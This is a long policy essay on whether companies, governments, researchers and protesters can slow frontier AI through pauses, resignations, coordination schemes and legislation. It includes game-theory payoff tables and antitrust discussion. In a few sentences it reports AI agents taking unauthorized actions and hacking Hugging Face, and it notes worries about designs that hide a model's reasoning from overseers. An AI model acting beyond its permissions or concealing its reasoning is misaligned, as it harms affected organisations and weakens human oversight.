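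Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, makes the same point about AI races in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He compares the situation to a stag hunt, in which each hunter does best by hunting the stag, but only if the others do too. If everyone says that their opponents will obviously race, they may make it true. Cooperation becomes more likely when an actor credibly shows that it is willing to cooperate.

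The game also shows how credible the sign has to be. If the chance of disaster is 50%, you should hold back only if you are more than 80% sure that your rival will. If it is 70%, being 29% sure is enough. A company that stops and publishes good evidence of danger could therefore influence its rivals in two ways: it could make them more afraid of building, and reassure them that they wouldn't be the only one holding back. The payoffs are invented, as Grace acknowledges, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures.

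Carlsmith also gives the best reply. Some developers may not believe in the danger, or may care so much about winning that they would race regardless of what others do. Even companies willing to stop may not follow the first one that does. If a second company would stop after seeing one stop, and a third after seeing two, the first company's refusal to continue could eventually stop all three. But if the other two are each waiting to see two companies stop, the first will stop alone. Supporters of a lone pause cite past remarks by Altman and by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that they would stop if the others did. Such remarks don't bind them to stop, and "the others" may include companies in China.

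*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, and that Anthropic was the second leading laboratory to disclose a pause. OpenAI's example may not have influenced Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic acted after incidents involving its own models, so the two companies may have had similar problems.

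Examples can discourage people too. If the first company to stop lost its customers and half its researchers while its rivals prospered, directors elsewhere would remember it for years.

### Why the actor need not be irreplaceable

A company does not have to be irreplaceable to matter. In the earlier example, the leader is two months ahead and would reach a capability in two years. If it stops for good, the loss of its lead delays that capability by two months. Other developers also lose what it contributes to their progress, and if their pace drops by about 7% as a result, the delay grows by another two months. For a capability four years away, a drop of about 4% would add the same two months.

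Whether 7% is a modest requirement depends on what happens to the company's people and chips. If none of them moved to rivals, the company would need to have supplied only 7% of everyone's progress. If other companies kept 80% of its contribution, it would need to have supplied over a third, which is a lot for one of three similar developers. But rivals could also lose 7% of their pace by becoming more careful. A rival would slow down by that much if it stopped its other work for just under four extra weeks of safety checks a year.

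The effect on governments could be larger. If a company's decision to stop added ten percentage points to the chance of a law that delayed dangerous systems by two years, the average gain would be 2.4 months, slightly more than the two-month lead. Only the added chance counts, because the law might have passed anyway. The gain is reduced by the chance that the company makes such a law less likely, for instance by ruining itself and losing its influence in the debate. If the law were lost this way 4% of the time, the average loss would be about one month.

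The outcomes behind an average like this are very uneven. Even on the favourable assumption, the pause would fail to produce the law nine times out of ten. If one actor paused alone and nothing changed politically, we would therefore learn little about whether the odds had justified the attempt. This makes the view hard to test and makes it easy for supporters to invent a convenient probability.

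The most serious disagreement among people who worry about AI may be about when to stop. A company can make its first dramatic halt only once. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", in which a developer slows down only as far as it can without falling behind, from "dropping out of the race", in which it accepts that others will overtake it. Because a lead gives a developer limited time, the developer has a reason to save it for when extra safety work is most valuable. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a 2026 forum post, describes this as a leading story of how AI could turn out well, with a safety-focused laboratory getting ahead and then slowing down as it approaches automated AI research.

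The chance of moving a government to act may also rise with time. Suppose it is 5% now and would be 15% in a year, after clearer evidence and more alarm inside other companies. Waiting would then triple the expected political effect, provided that the company still leads and the dangerous systems haven't arrived. But while it waits, the company keeps showing its rivals what works. After a year, it may also have more shareholders and customers to disappoint, and waiting another year may again look better than acting.

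## The view that only joint, binding limits work

Most campaigners for an AI pause don't want their own country or any single company to stop alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of opponents who miss this. In the post, a supporter keeps proposing a pause that China would have to join, and an opponent keeps replying that a unilateral pause would be close to treason. It quotes PauseAI, which it calls the biggest activist group in the area, as asking primarily for an international pause, under a treaty China would also sign.

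People who hold this view think a resignation, a company's pause or a national law matters mainly because it could lead to rules that apply to everyone. Felstead, a legal scholar, thinks one laboratory's pause would accomplish little. He points to the 2023 open letter that asked every laboratory to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. He thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

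David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a recent round of pause protests, has proposed that company leaders agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China, and then the rest of the world. One company can also make a conditional promise on its own, and doing so is much less of a sacrifice than pausing because the company carries on until the others are ready. But the promise achieves little unless the companies can tell whether the others have really stopped, and all of them would rather stop together than win.

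### When holding back pays

Suppose you and a rival developer must each choose to race or to "pace", which means going slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The first number in each pair is your result, and the second is your rival's.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You pace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You race | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If your rival paces, you get 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If your rival races, you get 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. You do better by racing in both cases, and so does your rival, so you both race and get 1 each when you could have had 3 each by both pacing. Explaining the benefits of pacing wouldn't resolve this prisoner's dilemma, because both developers already know them.

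Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because the developer that races also has to live with the danger it creates. If your rival races, you should still race. But if your rival paces, you now get 3 by pacing and only 2 by racing. Like the stag hunt, this is what game theorists call an assurance game. Let p be the chance that your rival paces. On average, pacing gives you 3p, and racing gives you 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Pacing is at least as good as racing when

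3p ≥ p + 1, which means p ≥ 1/2.

In the assurance game, one developer's restraint could change the outcome by raising its rival's estimate of p from, say, 40% to 60%. Inspectors could also raise that estimate. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither would be enough, because a developer gains by racing even when it is certain its rival will pace. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by passing a law that penalizes racing. If the penalty were more than one unit, each developer would do better by pacing, whatever the other did. If only half of those who raced were caught, the penalty would have to be more than two units.

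A voluntary arrangement also becomes harder to sustain as the number of developers grows. If you have four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of pacing, the chance that all four pace is only 41%. If any one of them could spoil the result for you by racing, then racing is your better choice even in the assurance game. You would need to be about 84% sure that each rival will pace for pacing to be better. This is one reason to want a law even if most companies are well-meaning.

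Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) treats caution as a matter of degree. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chance of winning by skimping on precautions. The danger tends to grow with the number of teams and the enmity between them. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites the result about enmity as a reason for laboratories to work together. In the assurance game above, if you dislike your rival so much that pacing while it races is worth −2 to you instead of 0, you should pace only if you are at least 75% sure that it will too.

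Less obviously, the danger in their model also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to skip precautions. Inspectors might therefore do more good by confirming that each developer is taking precautions than by revealing exactly how far ahead it is.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme in which one developer's discovery of a dangerous capability would stop the relevant work everywhere. It has five steps:

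1. Developers or outside assessors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers hear about the failure from the developer itself, from a public announcement or from a third party such as a shared auditor. They also pause their work on similar models.
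4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume the work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The third step deals with substitution. If a company that finds a danger has to stop alone, it loses its place to a rival, so it has a good reason not to look for dangers too carefully. If its closest rivals have to stop as well, it loses much less by testing honestly. Alaga and Schuett still expect some developers to skip the tests, since testing takes time. They suggest a protected way for employees to report this, or an outside body with the right to read documents and interview staff.

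The scheme would stop much less work than a general moratorium, because a pause would begin only after a model had failed and companies could use their idle chips for other projects. But the proposal leaves open how badly a model must do to fail, and which other models count as similar. Similarity could depend on a model's design, size, training data or compute. A rival could avoid a pause under a narrow definition by making a few changes to its model, while a broad definition could allow one company's failed test to stop most of the industry, including companies whose own models had passed.

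Alaga and Schuett say that participants should not publish the weights of frontier models, because nobody can withdraw published weights. This would be a large concession for the Chinese companies that compete by publishing them.

The scheme could be voluntary, backed only by public pressure. Developers could also sign a collective agreement, or each could sign a contract with the same auditor. In the strictest version, the law would require the tests and the pauses. Only this version could bind a developer that refused to take part, and only if the developer fell within the law's jurisdiction. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey statement did not cover the harder part of the scheme, which is getting rival laboratories to pause too.

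### From company standards to legislation

Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed broader coordination that would not depend on a failed test. The Indian Express describes its three steps. First, each frontier company would give embedded outside evaluators desks, badges, laptops and much the same access as its own risk staff. The evaluators would check whether the company trained and released its models as it claimed, and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

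Embedded evaluators could give rivals the assurance they need in the second game. One company can admit evaluators by itself, and Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to do so. But in the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If this continues, a rival may not learn enough from the evaluators' reports to risk slowing down.

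The second step is harder, and Amodei said parts of it would need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. President Trump dismissed the idea that AI might destroy humanity as a "HOAX", so he seemed unlikely to provide that support.

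On 30 November, Amodei published a second part with five principles for American legislation. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists them as risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that developers would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, and they would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. According to Common Dreams, the outline is more detailed and sets more explicit limits than the proposals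 of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

The waiting period shows what a common rule could add. Anthropic has said that it will wait 14 days on its own, as an experiment, after training any model that advances the frontier. If a developer finishes such a model every four months, a 14-day wait would mean doing its AI research with the older model for about an eighth of the time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would raise that to between half and three-quarters. A company that accepted the longer wait alone would give its rivals a large advantage. If they all had to wait, none would fall behind the others, although a foreign developer outside the law would still gain.

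Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he says that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but doubts that the rules would have enough force. A company that wanted to mislead the government could probably write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much, and testing achieves little if nothing happens after a bad result. Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and full participation would remove only the first objection.

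Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a stricter law. Casar responded to the November essay by promoting their bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning AI too powerful for humans to control. This would also be a joint, binding limit, but it would ban the systems that Amodei hopes to build more slowly.

### The case for an international halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, wants a worldwide halt. He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whichever company or country built it. On this view, the payoff of 4 for racing alone is too high and should be no better than the payoff when everyone races. A developer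 that believed this would see nothing to gain by racing. The main task is then to convince governments of the danger and have them check one another and stop anyone who remains unconvinced.

A halt in one country would also not be enough, since a foreign superintelligence would be just as deadly. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky's book says the goal is not for a country to "unilaterally cease AI research and fall behind". He wants enough major powers to say they are willing to halt that no country puts itself at a disadvantage by agreeing. A government could therefore start by declaring that it would sign an agreement if others did, without shutting anything down yet.

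The supporter in Astral Codex Ten's dialogue suggests a milder agreement, in which the United States and China would monitor each other's data centres, as nuclear powers have monitored each other's weapons. They would stop training new models but could keep running existing ones. They could also make the arrangements in advance, agree on a red line that would trigger the pause, and decide what evidence of control would end it. This preparation would be useful even if neither government wanted to stop now, because there might be little time to design inspections after a frightening accident.

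Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has asked for a freeze on training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure human control. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reports her proposal alongside Amodei's caution about China. He says an agreement must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that cheating would not be militarily decisive. He therefore wants to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and perhaps later add a shared speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He would also use chip controls to widen the American lead over the next three to five years, which he expects to make negotiation easier.

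There is disagreement about timing. Astral Codex Ten's supporter argues that China already has more reason than America to want a pause, because it is losing the race. A wider American lead might strengthen that reason, but it could also convince the Chinese government that the pause is meant to keep China in second place. The state newspaper *China Daily*, quoted by Tom's Hardware, has already said something similar, describing Amodei's plan as a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Anyone who expects dangerous systems within a year or two will also find three to five years of preparation much too slow.

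### The antitrust problem

American companies that want to slow down together also have a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the good and bad effects of an agreement between competitors, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. Felstead explains that a joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

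A company that pauses alone avoids the risk of making an illegal agreement with its rivals. A joint pause would be more effective if the companies promised to stop, notified one another, let inspectors verify compliance and punished anyone who cheated, but a plaintiff could use all of this as evidence of an illegal agreement. A shared auditor might reduce the risk, since each company would have a contract with the auditor instead of with its rivals. However, one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

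The companies could argue that the pause was for everyone's safety, but this defence has failed before. An association of engineers argued to the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic if the risk were a catastrophe caused by AI. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who could sue even if the federal government chose not to. A company might therefore refuse to join a pause that the courts would have upheld.

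Amodei has asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Federal agencies could also publish guidance on which safety cooperation they would accept, though this would not bind the states or private plaintiffs. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, since companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. In June, he thought this was the least likely solution in the near term.

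On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic*, who hope to represent paying subscribers across the country, allege that the companies made an illegal agreement largely in public. Levine (2026) summarizes their evidence in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, and Altman and Hassabis also endorsed it. The plaintiffs also claim that company representatives had been meeting regularly since July, and they cite that month's employee petition as an early sign of coordination.

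The plaintiffs say that subscribers get less for the same monthly price if models improve more slowly than they would under competition. They want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement. They admit that the slowdown had not yet affected any product when they sued, since models take months to develop. The companies' rapid releases in November may make the harm harder to prove, and a court could also decide that executives' praise for an essay does not amount to an agreement.

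Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself for safety. Their lead lawyer says that AI could "kill us all" if its makers control safety through private agreements. Neither their argument nor Felstead's would count against a pause that Congress required.

SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and take it to arbitration, a private alternative to court. The plaintiffs opposed this in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*), and by 16 November a judge had refused the separation (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling did not decide whether the companies had made an illegal agreement. The court had earlier scheduled a first case conference for 23 December.

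The suit could also discourage companies from acting alone. A company that pauses in the hope that others will follow naturally wants to invite them publicly and get an answer. The plaintiffs are using this kind of exchange as evidence of a conspiracy. Even if the plaintiffs lose, a cautious company may pause without saying what it hopes its rivals will do, which would make them less likely to follow.

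### The objection that a freeze protects the leaders

Smaller AI companies complain that a slowdown would preserve the current ranking. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a "privately coordinated slowdown" would benefit the few laboratories with the most compute, capital and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks locked-out rivals might have to sell themselves to a leader or close.

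The objection is strong against a rule that simply tells every developer to stop where it is. Bellamy's institute would stay six months behind for as long as the freeze lasted, while the leaders kept selling better models and saving money for the next race. The leaders would also be helping to write the rule, and Perplexity, another smaller company, says people should be sceptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its position.

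But a joint limit could apply only to the most capable models, which would let developers behind the frontier carry on. A company six months behind that kept up its pace would catch up during a six-month pause by the leaders, so the rule would help it compete. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for regulating frontier AI would exempt smaller developers, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It would cover only companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those rules concern testing, audits and disclosure, but a speed limit could use similar thresholds.

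Anyone worried about substitution could object that a well-funded start-up with no product could stay below both financial thresholds, continue while the leaders paused, and perhaps overtake them. Anthropic suggests reviewing the criteria every year and eventually basing them on what a model can do, because it expects dangerous models to need less compute in future. With a limit based on capability, smaller companies could catch up with the leaders but could not pass them without meeting the same safety conditions. This would require testing the smaller companies' models too.

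## Does one researcher's refusal, resignation or protest slow AI?

Scientists often make the same discovery independently, which suggests that science could advance without almost any one of them. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made separately. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a society has the knowledge and tools an invention requires, somebody is likely to make it.

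Robert Merton, another sociologist, took this further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 discoveries that more than one person made independently. Two people made the same discovery in 179 cases, and nine did in two cases. Merton suspected that many discoveries with one known author would have had more if others working on them hadn't given up when they saw the result in print. He still thought great scientists mattered, because one of them might make a dozen discoveries that would otherwise take a dozen people.

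But independent discoveries of the same idea can be years apart. All the discoverers came within a year of one another in only about a fifth of Merton's cases, and in about a third they were spread over a decade or more. A decade would be a very long delay in AI. The lists also include only ideas that several people had, so we can't use them to estimate how many ideas would have gone undiscovered without one particular person.

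Deaths are a better test because their causes usually have nothing to do with how promising the field is. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) compared the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly with the co-authors of similar scientists who lived. After a scientist died, their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

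The second study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, looked at whole fields after 452 such deaths. The star's former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the field. People who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and within roughly five years they had made up the shortfall. These newcomers seem to have stayed away while the star was alive because they didn't want to challenge the field's leaders. They went on to lead the fields with different ideas, drawing on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

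This evidence applies only partly to AI companies. Unlike a biologist who dies, a researcher who resigns can take their knowledge to a competitor, and the company can give their chips to a colleague the same day. Both differences make a resignation less disruptive than a death. But outsiders could fill the gap in biology because they could read the literature and apply for grants, whereas they can't read a frontier AI company's unpublished methods or use its computers. The biologists were at the top of their profession, so the loss of an ordinary researcher should matter much less.

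Judging by their pay, a few AI researchers seem very hard to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition drove pay packages for the most elite researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. No company would pay that much if the next candidate were nearly as good. But companies are paying partly for an advantage over the rival that loses the researcher, and that advantage doesn't speed up AI progress as a whole.

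### The delay from one departure

Suppose that 5,000 researchers contribute equally to frontier AI and one of them leaves. If nobody made up for the loss, the field would have 1/5,000 less effort. A year has 525,600 minutes, so a year's progress would take about 105 minutes longer. If a replacement and the remaining colleagues make up 90% of the loss, the delay is

525,600 × 1/5,000 × 0.1 ≈ 10 minutes

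for each year that the researcher stays away.

Some researchers do much more than others. If this one did 100 times as much as the average, and others could make up only half of it, the delay would be a little over three and a half days a year. It could be months for someone with an important idea that nobody else was pursuing, but few people who resign are in that position, and those who are may not know it. For nearly everyone else, the lost labor is too small to matter, so their resignation can slow AI only by changing what other people do.

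### Where people go when they leave

The most consequential resignations in AI so far may well have sped up its development. Anthropic's founders, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI over deep disagreements about safety and the pace of development, as Ynet's *אפילו המפתחים מפחדים* recounts. They kept building frontier models at a new company with new investors, and that company now competes with OpenAI for first place. The field kept their work and gained another well-funded developer.

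The researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic also affected safeguards. Anthropic published rules for testing its models in September 2023, before OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. Without the rivalry, OpenAI might have been slower, more reckless, or both. The case is good evidence that a small group can change AI's trajectory by leaving a company, but it gives little reason to think that a person can slow AI by taking the same skills to a more careful employer.

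Leaving the field altogether avoids this problem but can weaken a company's safety work. Say a company has 1,000 researchers, 50 of whom work on safety, and 20 of the safety researchers resign in protest. The company loses 2% of its researchers but 40% of its safety team. Its models may come out just as soon but be less safe, particularly if the replacements worry less about safety.

This is one reason Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, opposes what he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander wants a global pause but thinks we probably won't get one. He argues that without one, a lot will depend on whether people inside the companies take the dangers seriously, and under SURA those people would quit. Zvi replies that quitting while raising the alarm obviously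 works, and that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. The objection about safety teams is much weaker for researchers who make models more capable, since their employer loses no safety work when they leave.

Some people stay at AI companies because they hope to warn the world at a critical moment. A forum post for software engineers, *Should I work at a frontier AI lab?*, argues that this is unlikely to work for most of them. Companies will probably show the most important information only to senior staff, an employee can give such a warning only once, and the evidence must by then be clear enough to persuade others.

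### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years, almost all of them at OpenAI. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his thread, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he accepted that his leaving would not by itself slow the race.

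Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by exaggerating the company's power. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he promised in November to give to AI safety organisations. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so later.

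Colleagues supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes researchers at several companies urging their executives to pause. That week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and on 12 September Amodei published his essay on pacing. Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, who rarely agree, were among the members of Congress calling for investigations into AI.

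Coxon's resignation may not have caused all this by itself. OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published a report on the hack shortly before he quit. Coxon described it as a turning point for him, and it had presumably alarmed other people too. OpenAI had also just released a much more powerful model. Amodei's essay was 3,800 words long, so he may have started it before he heard from Coxon.

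Earlier warnings had much less effect. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter asking companies not to silence staff who criticized them over risks (The Hill). Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported another group of public resignations in February 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Coxon's message was familiar and asks why it spread this time.

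The most likely explanation is that many people already agreed with Coxon and were waiting for somebody to go first. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi calls him the tipping point of a "preference cascade", in which people reveal a privately held view once they see others doing so. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat quoted by The Irish Times, "It's what we've all been saying."

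If that is right, whistleblowers are partly replaceable too. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned publicly in October. If his resignation would have set off the same reaction, Coxon only brought it forward by about a month. That could still be worth far more than 10 minutes, depending on how companies and governments used the month.

So far, nothing suggests that the resignation has delayed a model. On the day Coxon quit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause," because China wouldn't. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models in November. That month, Coxon told AFP outside Anthropic's headquarters that only political action would slow the companies down (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026).

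### Pressure from inside and outside

Researchers who stay can influence their employer more directly. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, abandoned a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticized the group. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation towards supporting some of it, including an auditing bill in California. OpenAI says its positions depend mainly on how fast the technology is advancing. Executives were responding to a public backlash and a series of accidents as well as to the researchers.

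Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for more of this pressure, thinks it has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved. His *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* gives two reasons: many employees want to do the right thing, and companies fear that their staff will come to see them as the bad guys and leave. On this view, resignations matter because they show companies that staff who complain about safety may actually leave.

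Speaking up can put a researcher's job at risk, though. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in the autumn of 2026. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information, while all three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. They had argued inside the company against model designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning from humans, and Balesni had proposed that companies agree not to use such designs. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns. If he is right, the firings may have done more harm by discouraging warnings than by ending the three researchers' work at OpenAI.

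Protesters outside the companies have fewer ways to apply pressure. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop if the other developers did. Both companies continued developing AI. A year later, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on Americans to walk out on 20 October 2026, with partners including National Nurses United and the Sunrise Movement. Nurses who walk out don't withdraw labor from AI development, and neither do hunger strikers from outside the companies, so these protests can slow AI only by moving politicians, customers or employees. Their effect on public opinion is hard to separate from that of the summer's hacks.

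### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The employee letter of July 2026 had many more signatures than the 2024 letter, but its request was much less immediate. The signatories asked for help in developing the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One of their main concerns was that recursive self-improvement might produce systems with goals their developers had not intended (Fortune, 2026).

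akrolsmir's copy of the signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), made on 28 July, has 1,134 names and anonymous entries, and Willison, a software developer, gives a total of 1,324 in a post from early August. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes an early count by company, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff (rounded) |
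|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

These shares understate the support among researchers, because the staff numbers include salespeople, lawyers and other non-researchers. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But almost a quarter of the people on the first list (267 of 1,134) stayed anonymous, although signing the letter didn't require them to give anything up and both Anthropic and OpenAI soon endorsed it. Presumably far fewer people would agree to stop work than signed the letter.

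The letter was also not quite a revolt against the companies' leaders, since Amodei signed it and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios. Nate Soares complained that the letter was "softpedaling". He wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, somebody would close the bridge immediately. Zvi thinks that a stronger letter would have lost important signatures, which is probably true.

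The letter's clearest effect was to make it respectable for people inside the companies to talk about slowing down. "Pacing" became the word executives used in September. The letter also showed signatories how many colleagues shared their worries, which may have made it easier for them to support Coxon six weeks later. But the signatories had asked for government action, and Bessent's response that September was not encouraging.

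### When researchers act together

AI company employees have shown that they can force a decision within days. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board brought him back and resigned. He returned that week, and most of the board left.

The staff were in an unusually strong position. Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, and they could have continued the same work on its computers, so they risked little by threatening to leave. A pending share sale also gave many of them a financial reason to want the company back to normal. Staff who went on strike to slow AI would have neither advantage, because no company would offer to pay them for not working and the strike would threaten the value of their own shares.

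Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military work. Before she left, she had organized a demonstration and used her own leave to stop work for a while, HR NEWS reports in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She concluded that petitions weren't enough and that the staff should have gone on strike.

In May 2026 a forum post, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposed a way to reduce the risk researchers take by acting first. Each researcher would promise to stop working on more capable models for at least K months, but only if at least N employees of every frontier company made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would verify the signatories' employment. Until the condition was met, it would keep their names secret and publish the number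 of pledges at each company without naming the companies. The proposal was partly inspired by biologists who agreed to stop working towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

According to the post, the pledge would help even before it took effect, because a conditional promise to give up pay and perhaps a job is stronger evidence of concern than a signature on a letter. But the post offers no real way to confirm where someone works without any risk of alerting the employer. Foreign researchers on American H-1B visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find another sponsor, and researchers in China might face worse consequences.

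The plan requires N people from every company, which is both its attraction and its biggest weakness. The post lists seven companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and any one of them could prevent the pledge from taking effect. According to Zvi, xAI was conspicuously missing from the July letter. If the organizers leave such companies out, those companies will keep developing AI. A commenter estimated that the less trustworthy developers were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year's halt would fail without them, though a three-month halt might work.

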